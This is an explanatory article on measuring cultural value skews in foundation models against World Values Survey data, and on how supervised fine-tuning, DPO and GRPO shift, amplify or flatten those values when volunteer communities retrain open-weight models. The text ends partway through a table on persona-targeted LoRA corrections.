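# Can community-run fine-tuning and moderation correct value skews in foundation models?

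## What value skews are and how they are measured

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. Most research on the values of these models concerns language models, which learn to continue text and, after further training, to answer questions and follow instructions. A model's output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. Models with published weights are called open-weight models, and anyone can download, run and change them. Examples include Meta's Llama models and many of Alibaba's Qwen models.

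People usually change a published model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it is trained on comparisons between answers so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred kind. Developers use both methods before they release a model, partly for safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Later fine-tuning by other people can weaken this safety training. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training, so hobbyists, students and language activists can do it too. The result is a variant of the original model. People also make variants by merging two models, or by compressing one so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Since anyone can make a variant of a variant, a popular model soon has a long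 chain of descendants, called its lineage.

Volunteers who fine-tune and moderate a model together need a way to make decisions. Volunteer governance is the rule-making, moderation and leadership that unpaid members of an online community provide. It is much older than language models, and Wikipedia, Reddit forums and many free-software projects rely on it. Such communities are known to be vulnerable to capture, in which a small group gains control of decisions and uses them for its own ends, and to norm drift, in which what the community accepts or rewards changes gradually without anyone deciding that it should. There is no obvious reason to expect communities that train models to avoid either problem.

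In a fine-tuning community, "moderation" covers three different jobs. Data moderators decide which example answers and comparisons go into the dataset. Member moderators decide who may contribute, vote or speak, and what happens to people who break the rules. Variant moderators decide which published variants the community lists, labels or takes down. A project can easily succeed at one of these jobs and fail at another. For example, it can ban an abusive member but leave everything that member wrote in the dataset, or clean the dataset while a variant trained on the old one stays in use. Taking a variant down also has limited effect, because other people may already have copied it or repackaged it under another account or in another format.

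### Skew relative to whom

Community fine-tuning is meant to let people correct a model that expresses their values badly. To judge whether they have succeeded, we need to say what was wrong with the model.

Value skew is a systematic gap between the values a model expresses and those of a stated population. The term is meaningless unless the population is named, because the same answer can be typical in one country and unusual in another. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a survey question about whether immigration strengthens cultural diversity, and the model chose "agree". So did 71% of Dutch respondents, but only 19% of Iraqis. On this question, the gap is small relative to the Netherlands and large relative to Iraq. One odd answer is not a skew, because the gap must be systematic. The definition concerns what the model writes and does not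 require it to hold values in the way a person does.

Most researchers in this field use the World Values Survey to find out what a population thinks. It has run since 1981 and covers 120 countries across seven waves, according to King's College London's *Trust in trouble?* (2023). Interviewers read out standard questions with fixed answers. For instance, the sixth question in the seventh-wave questionnaire is how important religion is in the respondent's life, and the possible answers are very important, rather important, not very important and not at all important. Other questions offer five degrees of agreement, a scale from one to ten, or a list to pick from.

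Fixed answers make it easy to ask a model the same question. The researcher gives the model the question and the options, records its choice, repeats this as often as the budget allows, and compares the spread of answers with that in the country of interest. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the survey as particularly suited to this comparison. The method goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, and *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), by Tao, Viberg and colleagues.

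### From two sets of answers to one number

Suppose that 40% of the people in a country call religion very important, 30% rather important, 20% not very important and 10% not at all important. A model asked the same question many times gives these answers 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, respectively. How far apart are the two sets of answers?

For questions whose answers have an order, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, use the normalised Wasserstein distance. One can picture the model's answers as four heaps of earth in a row. The distance is the least work that turns the model's heaps into the people's, where work means the share of earth moved times the number of places it moves, divided by the greatest number of places any of it could move. There is a shortcut for the calculation. Add up each side's shares from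 the first answer onward, take the gap between the two running totals at each step, sum the gaps, and divide by the number of answers minus one:

distance = (|P₁ − M₁| + |P₂ − M₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Mₖ₋₁|) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of answers, and P and M are the running totals for the people and the model.

| Answer | People | Model | People, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
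| Very important | 40% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rather important | 30% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Not very important | 20% | 30% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Not at all important | 10% | 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The gaps sum to 1.0, and dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.33. The distance ranges from 0, when the two spreads are identical, to 1, when everyone in the country gives the answer at one end and the model always gives the answer at the other. In this example, the model's average answer is one step further from religion than the people's average, out of a possible three.

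Questions whose answers have no natural order, such as a choice among national priorities, need a different measure. For these, Wedgwood and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share. It treats any two different answers as equally far apart.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far a model's answers are from a country's, but not in which direction. A model that always replies "very important" has running totals of 1, 1 and 1, so its gaps are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It scores 0.33, the same as the previous model, even though it is more religious than the country and the previous model is less religious. A community that wants to know which way to correct a model also needs a signed measure.

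The distance also penalizes a model for always giving the same answer. In the example, the best single answer is the median, "rather important". A model that gives it every time has gaps of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and scores 0.27. So a model that always gives the public's median answer can still appear more than a quarter of the scale away from public opinion, because people's answers vary. Whether that counts as a skew depends on what the model is for. It matters to someone who uses the model to simulate an electorate, but someone who asks it for advice may not want a different answer on every tenth try.

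Studies differ in how they sample a model's answers. Zhou and colleagues sampled as many answers from each model as there were respondents in each country, then compared the spread of the two sets of answers. Other studies use only the model's single most likely answer. According to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), this shortcut misestimates both a model's average fit with a population and the variety of the model's answers.

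### How large the skew is in 2026

Value skews can be measured in the personal advice chatbots give, which people ask for more often than they ask a chatbot to fill in a survey. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) audited such advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its ten dilemmas included an arranged marriage without affection, a husband who wants his wife to give up her job, and a manager who is about to make a costly mistake. The prompts were written as if from users in ten countries. Some were in English and some in a local language, with or without a sentence naming the country, and they produced 840 responses. Two other language models scored each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted an "anchor", a score for the user's country taken from the World Values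 Survey.

The average difference was +0.76 toward individualism, with +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India. Japan's difference was in the opposite direction, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata interprets this as a sign that the models have learned an outdated picture of Japan as group-minded.

The country figures do not deserve much trust. The audit ties every dilemma to one of five survey questions, but it mislabels all of them except the one on religion. Question 45, which it uses to measure attitudes to divorce and compares with the two marriage dilemmas, is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Question 75, labelled gender roles, is about confidence in universities. Question 71, labelled authority, is about confidence in the government, and question 31, labelled obedience, is about whether men make better business executives. The International Household Survey Network's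 data catalogue also lists question 71 as confidence in the government (*World Values Survey*, 2024) and question 75 as confidence in universities (*World Values Survey*, 2023). Unless the question numbers are misprints, Japan's anchor for "divorce", a perfect 5.00, records what Japanese people think about respect for authority.

That 5.00 is also odd because the audit explains anchors of exactly 1.00 or 5.00 as national averages at the end of the answer scale, which would require every respondent in a country to pick the same extreme answer. It seems more likely that the rescaling used the range from the lowest country to the highest, which would stretch the differences between countries.

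The scores still support a more modest finding, that the three models leaned towards the individual, at least according to the two other language models used as judges. Before any subtraction, the advice scored about 4 on the judges' scale, where 3 means balanced. The judges may share the lean, as the audit acknowledges. These anchors cannot establish how far the advice departs from Nigerian or Japanese opinion.

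The July 2026 test by Wedgwood and colleagues is more reliable because it compares each model answer with human answers to the same question. It covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight Qwen3-235B, using 101 survey questions and 13 pairings of a language with a country, from Arabic in Egypt to Chinese in China. When the models answered in English and the prompt mentioned no country, their average gap from the national samples was between 0.31 and 0.37, about as large as the gap in the worked example. The study has 21,008 responses, exactly one for each combination of question, pairing, model and the four kinds of prompt. Each comparison is therefore between a single answer and a whole population, so part of the gap would remain even for a model that always gave the median reply.

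Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Do LLMs Have Values?* by putting 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They compared the spread of each model's answers with those of about 95,000 survey respondents on ten dimensions of value, such as power, tradition and self-direction. The greatest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most of the models were further than that from the country they most resembled. About 92% of the models' squared distance came from a shift in the average, and the rest came from their narrower range of answers. Open-weight models scattered more widely than closed ones, and some overlapped with the edge of the human range.

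If this is right, calling the skew "Western" is only partly accurate, since the models are not very like Westerners either. But the people answered survey questions while the models answered 625 scenarios that the researchers had designed, so some of the distance between them may come from this difference in method.

Researchers keep finding the Western lean, including in the open-weight models that volunteers would start from. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five such models to answer as people in 234 occupations. They placed the answers on the same map that Tao and colleagues had used, which condenses ten survey questions into two coordinates. One runs from survival to self-expression, or roughly from a concern with security to a concern with autonomy and tolerance, and the other runs from traditional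 to secular values. The models answered in a more secular way as auditors than as dancers, and in a more traditional way as theologians than as either, but nearly all of the movement was within the part of the map around Protestant Europe and its neighbours.

### Naming the country in the prompt

One remedy that requires no training is to tell the model which country matters. Wedgwood and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt, which either stated that the user came from the country, asked the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. They also tried asking in the local language without naming a country. The table gives the average gap that remained in each case.

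| Model | English, no country | Local language only | User's country stated | Model answers as a national | Model predicts a national's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.341 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36–0.37 | 0.348 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.31–0.32 | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

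Translation alone barely narrowed the gap, and it widened the gap for Qwen. Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three country prompts worked equally well. But prediction removed only about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, about a tenth for Qwen, and less than a tenth for Claude. Gemini's figure excludes the fifth of the questions for which it gave no usable answer.

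The gains were largest for countries far from the English-speaking norm and on conspicuous topics such as belief in God. Jordan's were the largest for three of the four models. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, Qwen's predictions were further from the survey than its default answers. Answers to questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult to predict, and GPT-5.4 did not predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. A model that represented countries only roughly, as "religious" or "secular", would produce this pattern.

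A model that correctly predicts a Jordanian's answer has learned something about Jordan, but its own advice to a Jordanian may not change. Wedgwood and colleagues saw much smaller gains when the prompt merely stated the user's country, which is closer to what happens in an ordinary conversation. The audit by Jeripity Venkata suggests that language can also affect advice. This finding does not depend on the audit's faulty anchors, since it compares advice with advice. With the country stated in both cases, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, while GPT-5.4's showed no significant difference.

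Models built for one language did not do better either. When Jais, an Arabic model, had to predict Arab respondents' answers, its answers moved slightly further from theirs, while those of all four large models moved closer. These scores measure change from each model's own default answers in English, so a model whose defaults were already close would have had little room to improve. Those four models are also far larger than Jais. The result shows that Jais predicts Arab respondents' answers poorly, but not how well its default answers represent Arabic speakers.

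### Wording, option order and refusals

A sceptic will object that the model's answers are too unstable to mean anything, because slightly rewording a question changes them.

Measurements of value skews can be noisy. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the study by Tao and colleagues with twelve models, varying the random seed and the wording and tone of the instructions. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise (the spread across seeds plus the spread across wordings) with the signal (the spread between models). The noise was larger than the signal in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the cultural map, which is comparable to the distance between countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave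 a different answer to 25 of 29 rewordings than to the reference wording.

All ten models that could be placed on the map nevertheless landed in its self-expressive half. This is consistent with Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio, because the signal in that ratio is the difference between one model and another. If all models lean the same way, that difference is small and the ratio is high, however far the group lies from Nigeria or Egypt. We therefore often cannot rank two models, but we may still be able to distinguish a model from a population. The skew a community complains of may well be real, but noise can hide the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned variant. A measured shift is evidence of a change only if it is larger than rewording alone would produce.

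The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a test in which the correct answers were spread evenly over four letters but an older model, LLaMA-30B, chose A 35% of the time and D 16%. It also reports a finding by Meyer and colleagues about personality questionnaires, which often include both a statement and its reverse. People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, but across 56 language models, those that agreed with the statement tended to agree with its reverse too. If all the items in a survey were worded in the same direction, this tendency to agree would look like a coherent set of values.

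Newer tests respond by varying the order of the answers or by replacing survey items with scenarios. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) presents the same question about religion with its answers in both ascending and descending order. *Whose Norms?* (2026) swaps the answer that fits the local culture between option A and option B, finds that the swap affects several models' answers, and recommends random placement. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models 224 short scenarios in which both courses of action are legitimate. The models' ranking was more consistent than chance across roles, topics, two languages and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's word choice is), but their scores varied with the role. Models chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when they judged someone else's conduct and 57% when they acted for the user.

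The benchmark makes progress on one problem but introduces another. It kept its options in a fixed order, and in the 141 items where the researchers could identify the option that counts towards the score, that option came second 129 times. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore look emancipated. More importantly here, no people have taken the test, so it can show that one model is more secular than another but cannot measure a skew relative to a population.

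Rewriting a survey question can make the answers noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad rephrased an item about God because one model refused to answer the original, and the rephrased item became the noisiest in the set. When they restored the survey's wording, the item's noise fell by about a third, but the refusals came back. Refusals leave a serious gap in the data because they affect some of the questions on which cultures differ most. Llama-3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all thirty prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, declined the one on national pride. A project could make a skew disappear from the statistics just by training its model to refuse such questions.

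### What would count as a fix

Suppose that a community can measure the gap well enough. What should it aim for?

A correction might aim to match one community. This is the clearest target, since there is only one population and one distance to reduce, but it still leaves a choice. A model can reproduce the full spread of a country's opinion, including minority views, or it can give everyone the majority's answer. Zhang and colleagues sorted their survey respondents into five types of value profile and found that every country has a mix of types, in proportions that differ between countries. Matching a country's values with a single answer therefore favors some of its people over others.

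A single model that gives everyone the same answers cannot match every country when countries disagree. Suppose one country splits 40/30/20/10 across the four answers to the question about religion and another splits 10/20/30/40. The Wasserstein distance between them is 0.33. By the triangle inequality, the model's distances from the two countries must add up to at least 0.33, so it must be at least 0.17 from one of them. A model that gives each answer a quarter of the time reaches this minimum, at 0.17 from both, but matches neither. The community can instead make the model's answers depend on who is asking, through country prompts or separate variants for separate communities. Or it can give up on matching and look for common ground, for instance through group-aware consensus, a voting rule that accepts a statement only if every opinion group supports it. Relying on common ground leaves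 the model without guidance wherever the groups disagree.

A community might instead try to remove any preference, so that the model takes no side, but this goal is less well defined than it sounds. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to write the case for a position, the case against it and a neutral passage, on 14 topics in 16 languages. It then located each neutral passage on the line between the model's own two cases. The neutral point moved with the language of the prompt. Systematic variation was only 12% of the total, and the remaining 88% came from differences among the prompts within a single language and topic. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%. Almost all of the language effect was specific to the topic, so no fixed correction for Greek or Arabic would remove it. All models saw the same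 translated phrases, so some of the apparent language effect may come from the translations. A community that trained its model to be neutral in English would have little reason to expect neutrality in Hindi. It would also have to choose the two poles that define the midpoint. Populations rarely sit at the midpoint, so a perfectly neutral model would still show a skew relative to most of them.

All of these aims assume that a smaller gap is better, at least for the population in question. Zhou and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They had five models answer World Values Survey questions, and had three language models judge whether each answer conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The share of conflicting answers was 11.9% for GPT-4, 14.0% for Qwen and 15.6% for BLOOM, a multilingual model. Qwen and BLOOM were the two models furthest from Western values. The paper's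 headline figure, that such models were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflict with human rights, is the difference in percentage points between their shares and GPT-4's.

The figure is weak evidence of a general trade-off. GPT-3.5 was the most Western of the five, yet at 13.9% it did no better than Qwen, and it had the highest share of all under the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Some of the judgements are also strange. For example, "fairly often" counted as a violation when the question was how often opposition candidates are kept from running. That answer describes elections, accurately or not, without endorsing the practice.

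When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never", as did 91% of respondents in New Zealand and 23% in Tajikistan. On this question the model has a large skew relative to Tajikistan, and the only way to reduce it is to make the model more tolerant of wife-beating. A national average seems a poor guide to what the Tajik women in the sample would want from an adviser, which is a reason to look beyond it, but the skew is calculated from national totals. A community that fine-tunes a model towards a population's answers will therefore have to decide which of those answers the model should not learn, and it will need a standard other than closeness to the population's answers.

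## How fine-tuning changes a model's values

Once a community has settled on the answers it wants, it has to train the model to give them. A language model answering a multiple-choice question assigns a probability to each option, and fine-tuning changes those probabilities by adjusting the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation do this in different ways, and the difference is important mainly when the people supplying the data disagree.

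Supervised fine-tuning tends to make a model reproduce the proportions of answers in its training data, whatever probabilities it started with. For each example, training adjusts the model's weights to make the example's answer more probable. This reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer. Suppose that 70% of the volunteers' examples answer a question with A and 30% answer it with B. If the model could set its probabilities freely, the average penalty would be lowest when A had a probability of 0.7.

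Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The program keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference, and trains the model to favour the chosen answer more strongly than the reference does. If 70% of the pairs prefer A to B, and the model can again set its probabilities freely, training settles at

odds of A over B = (odds in the reference model) × (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

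where β is a setting that the trainer picks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. The 70:30 majority then multiplies the odds of A by about 4,800, and a model that began evenly divided ends up giving A more than 99.9% of the time. If the pairs split evenly, the multiplier is 1 and the model keeps whatever leaning it had. Real training usually stops well short of this endpoint, but the formula explains why DPO tends both to exaggerate majorities and to preserve old preferences.

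In a third method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If the rule rewards A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, a model that always answers A gets an average reward of 0.70, while one that answers A 70% of the time gets only 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The model therefore maximises its reward by never giving the minority answer. But when all the sampled answers are the same, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing from that round.

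### Example answers set the values early

Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning first and preference optimisation afterwards. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models through these stages to see when their values changed. They started from Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (a base model has learned to continue text but has had no later training). At many points during training, they asked each model 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

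The models' stances changed early in supervised fine-tuning, and the direction depended on the dataset. The two datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, were both built to teach models to follow instructions. Training on WildChat, which consists of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral replies about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, which consists of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the supportive share by 15 points and left the neutral share almost unchanged. These shifts matched the datasets' own leanings, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

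Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference optimisation, using two popular public datasets of human or machine judgements, and concluded that these caused "minimal to no value drift". That slightly overstates the result. On one dataset, the share of supportive replies rose by 5 to 11 points for abortion, by up to 18 for immigration (more than Alpaca's effect on that topic) and by up to 27 for climate change. Still, most of the changes were smaller than those from WildChat, and the researchers' explanation is convincing. The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets differ mainly in length, tone and style, and if both answers in a pair express the same values, comparing them gives almost no information about values.

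To test this explanation, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. Training the smaller Llama model on these pairs with DPO raised its support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were labelled as preferred. When the researchers swapped the labels, the model moved only partway towards opposition, because its earlier training had made it unlikely to give opposing answers. A second method, SimPO, raised support by 15 points. A third, PPO, barely moved the model in either direction, because it penalises departures from the starting model.

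A community that collects ordinary votes on which of two answers is better may change its model's style much more than its values. For the votes to affect values, the community has to show voters answers that disagree with each other.

### From 70% of the data to 90% of the answers

Volunteers will rarely be unanimous, and Liu and colleagues measured what happens when they disagree. They took multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They put half of each set into the training data, with every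 question reworded in 25 ways, and left out the other half.

For each pair of groups, the study used eleven data mixtures, in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. It trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, along five paths. One path used only supervised fine-tuning, and the other four followed it with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Every stage before the last used evenly balanced data, so any imbalance came from the last stage.

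Two scores summarise the results. If n₁ is the number of test questions on which the model gives the first group's most common answer, and n₂ is the number on which it gives the second group's, then

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often. The amplification score compares this with p, the first group's share of the training data:

amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5
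amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

In an invented example, 70% of the data comes from group 1. When the community tests the model on 100 questions, the model gives group 1's answer to 88, group 2's answer to 10, and some other answer to 2. Excluding those last 2, agreement with group 1 is 88/98, or about 0.90, so amplification is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Group 2 supplied 30% of the data, but the model gives its answer to only 10% of the questions.

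This example is close to what Liu and colleagues observed. The table shows their amplification scores in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. The highest possible value, averaged over the mixtures they used for this score, is 25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
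| Supervised, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Supervised, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Supervised, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions covered in training, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and training path amplified the imbalance. Paths that ended in GRPO amplified it least, even though the best strategy under GRPO is to ignore the minority. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training signal fades once the model's sampled answers agree, especially if an earlier round of DPO has made the model very confident in its answers.

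Much of the amplification seen with supervised fine-tuning probably arises because the test records only the model's most probable answer. The training itself should reproduce the proportions in the data. But a model that had learned a 70:30 split perfectly on every question would give the majority's answer every time and score 1.0. Liu and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the analysis with the full probabilities. They still found amplification, but less, and the drop was largest for supervised fine-tuning.

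Their check is inconclusive. The second score measures whether the model's probabilities are closer to one group's survey answers than to the other's, and the two groups' answers are often similar. Suppose that 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans agree with a statement. A model that agrees 70% of the time gets the maximum score because it agrees more often than Democrats do, even if 70% is exactly the rate of agreement in its training data.

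After supervised fine-tuning on balanced data, the models' confidence in their top answer was below 0.25, on a scale where 0 means that all options are equally likely and 1 means certainty. After both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, it was about 0.7. If a chatbot draws its answers at random according to their probabilities, users would therefore still see the minority's answer fairly often after supervised fine-tuning alone, but much less often after both steps.

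In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) also found flattening. They fine-tuned six open-weight models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries and asked the models to reply as particular people, such as a female teacher in China. The models' answers moved between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100 closer to those of real respondents, but they also became much more alike. On a score of how much replies differed between personas from different countries, real people scored 37.9, the original models between 17.5 and 31.2, and every fine-tuned model below 11. On a typical question, people used 3.6 different options, while the fine-tuned models used little more than one.

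The models usually settled on the majority's answer, although one Qwen model, trained without American and Australian data, settled on an answer about religious services that only 6% of people had given. Some of the gains may have come from choosing safe middle answers, which are a good way to raise a score that gives partial credit for being close.

### How far the lesson carries

The right-hand column of the table shows results for questions that were absent from the training data. On these, the models still moved towards the group that dominated the data, but by less than its share would suggest. Once one group had about 70% of the data, adding more of its answers made little difference. Training on 78 questions about one set of issues therefore gives only partial control over how a model answers when a user raises a new issue.

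Liu and colleagues added up to five times as many general-knowledge questions as opinion questions to the training data, but this reduced amplification only slightly. Having the model reason before it answers worked better. When the training data included a short chain of reasoning for each answer, agreement followed the data's proportions fairly closely. A community could copy this method, but GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the community would be training its model on another model's account of why people believe what they do.

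A more serious problem with these results is that the effect reversed in most cases when Liu and colleagues tested the trained models with the same options in reverse order. A model trained mostly on Democratic answers, for example, sided more with Republicans. The models seem to have learned mostly which option number to give, and much less about the opinion attached to it. This could also explain some of the carry-over to new questions. On the religion questions used in training, for instance, evangelicals' most common answer had the higher number 67% of the time, so a general habit of picking high numbers would look like an evangelical leaning.

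The free-text answers in the study by Bhatia and colleagues show that training data can change the positions a model takes in ordinary prose. However, the exact amplification figures may not apply to a chatbot that is never given numbered options.

### Undoing an existing preference

Volunteers who fine-tune a model need to know whether more training can remove the lean it already has. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B eleven starting preferences on the party questions, from wholly Republican (a Democratic agreement score of 0.00) to almost wholly Democratic (0.99). They then trained each version further with every mixture of opinions.

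A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought all eleven versions to equal agreement with the two parties when between 40% and 60% of the new data was Democratic. The same was true of Qwen and OLMo. With DPO, balanced data left the models close to where they had started, as the formula predicts. Rebalancing a strongly partisan model required new data with a clear majority from the other side.

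For some starting points, no mixture brought the model to equal agreement. When further training used only DPO or only GRPO, this was true of at most 2 of the 11 versions of each model. It was more common when there were two further stages and the first repeated the original imbalance. With DPO first and GRPO second, 4 versions of Llama, 5 of Qwen and 8 of OLMo never reached equal agreement. In the opposite order, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0. GRPO is at a disadvantage here because a model that always gives the same answer never produces the alternative that the scoring rule would reward.

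The researchers had implanted these preferences themselves, with a few thousand examples about the same questions. A developer's own training is far more extensive, but one result suggests that it is no harder to override, at least for supervised fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues repeated the party experiment with models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions, the agreement scores differed from those of the base models by only 0.02 on average.

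A model can pass such a test and still revert easily. Liu and colleagues halved the effect of the last training stage in models whose original leaning had been clear. If training had changed that leaning, 32% to 38% of answers flipped to the other group's, compared with only 2% or 3% if the leaning had stayed the same throughout. Fine-tuning on just 40 opposing examples flipped 55% of Qwen's answers and 64% of OLMo's where the leaning had changed, compared with 20% and 26% where it had not.

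In a model with a long lineage, someone could merge a corrected variant with its uncorrected parent for an unrelated reason, such as better coding, and bring back part of the old skew without noticing. A simple way to merge the two is to average their weights, which has much the same effect as halving the correction.

### Values that pass from one model to another

Writing thousands of example answers by hand is slow, so developers may have a stronger model write them. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. An obvious risk is that the teacher's opinions appear in the training answers, as with the supportive slant of Alpaca's synthetic answers. Liu and colleagues investigated whether the teacher's values can also reach the student through material unrelated to opinions.

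Researchers picked pairs of Llama teacher models with opposite leanings and had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from one of three sets: filling in a missing noun, general knowledge, or school arithmetic. Three smaller student models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, then trained only on those answers. On the opinion questions used to train the teachers, agreement differed by an average of 63 percentage points between the two teachers in a pair. Their students differed by 5.6 points for OLMo, 3.6 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen, always in the same direction as their teachers.

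Part of this may again come from option numbers. On the missing-noun questions, one pair of teachers with opposite religious leanings differed by 65 points in how often they chose option 1. But the preferences also passed through the general-knowledge answers, which labeled their options with letters, and through the arithmetic, which had no options. The effect seems real but small. Repeating the original opinion training with a different random seed typically changed a model's agreement score by 1 to 8 points, so Qwen's 1.5-point effect would be hard to detect in any single run.

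Researchers disagree about whether such hidden transfer, which they call subliminal learning, works between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small teacher models a preference for a particular animal, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained student models on the numbers. When teacher and student began as the same Pythia model, 97% of the students favoured the animal more than any student of an unbiased teacher, and in those cases the median increase in the animal's probability was 35 points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, only 14% of students passed that test, with a median increase of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model for cats, dogs or tigers. The two findings are compatible, because a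 smaller experiment could easily miss an effect that appears in about one run in seven.

For a community, the main danger is therefore in the teacher model's visible output, which data moderators can read. The hidden channel matters mostly when the teacher is closely related to the model the community is training, such as an earlier variant in the same lineage.

### Correcting one group at another's expense

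The experiments so far treat a model's values as a balance between two groups, but a real correction also affects people nobody had in mind. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes an attempt to help the people a model served worst, then a check of how it affected everyone else.

Czolgowski and Iyasele defined 63 personas by country, sex, age and education, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The countries were China, the United States and Slovakia, which stood in for Poland because the latest survey wave has no Polish data. They had three models each answer as every persona 100 times, rating how important God is in their life from 1 to 10. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and those of real people in the same group. For each model they fine-tuned, they picked the five personas with the most clearly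 bad scores and trained the model on those personas' most common answers to other survey questions, leaving out everything about religion.

The training used LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Training Bielik-11B, a Polish model, took 1,180 question-and-answer pairs and less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor. The next table shows the average distance before training and the average percentage change afterwards.

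| Model and country of personas | Distance before | Change for the five targets | Change for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B, United States | 0.288 | −16.8% | +6.3% |
| Bielik-11B, Slovakia | 0.249 | no targets | −10.4% |
| Bielik-11B, China | 0.173 | no targets | +50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, United States | 0.348 | no targets | −13.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, Slovakia | 0.286 | no targets | +1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, China | 0.436 | +13.9% | +27.6% |

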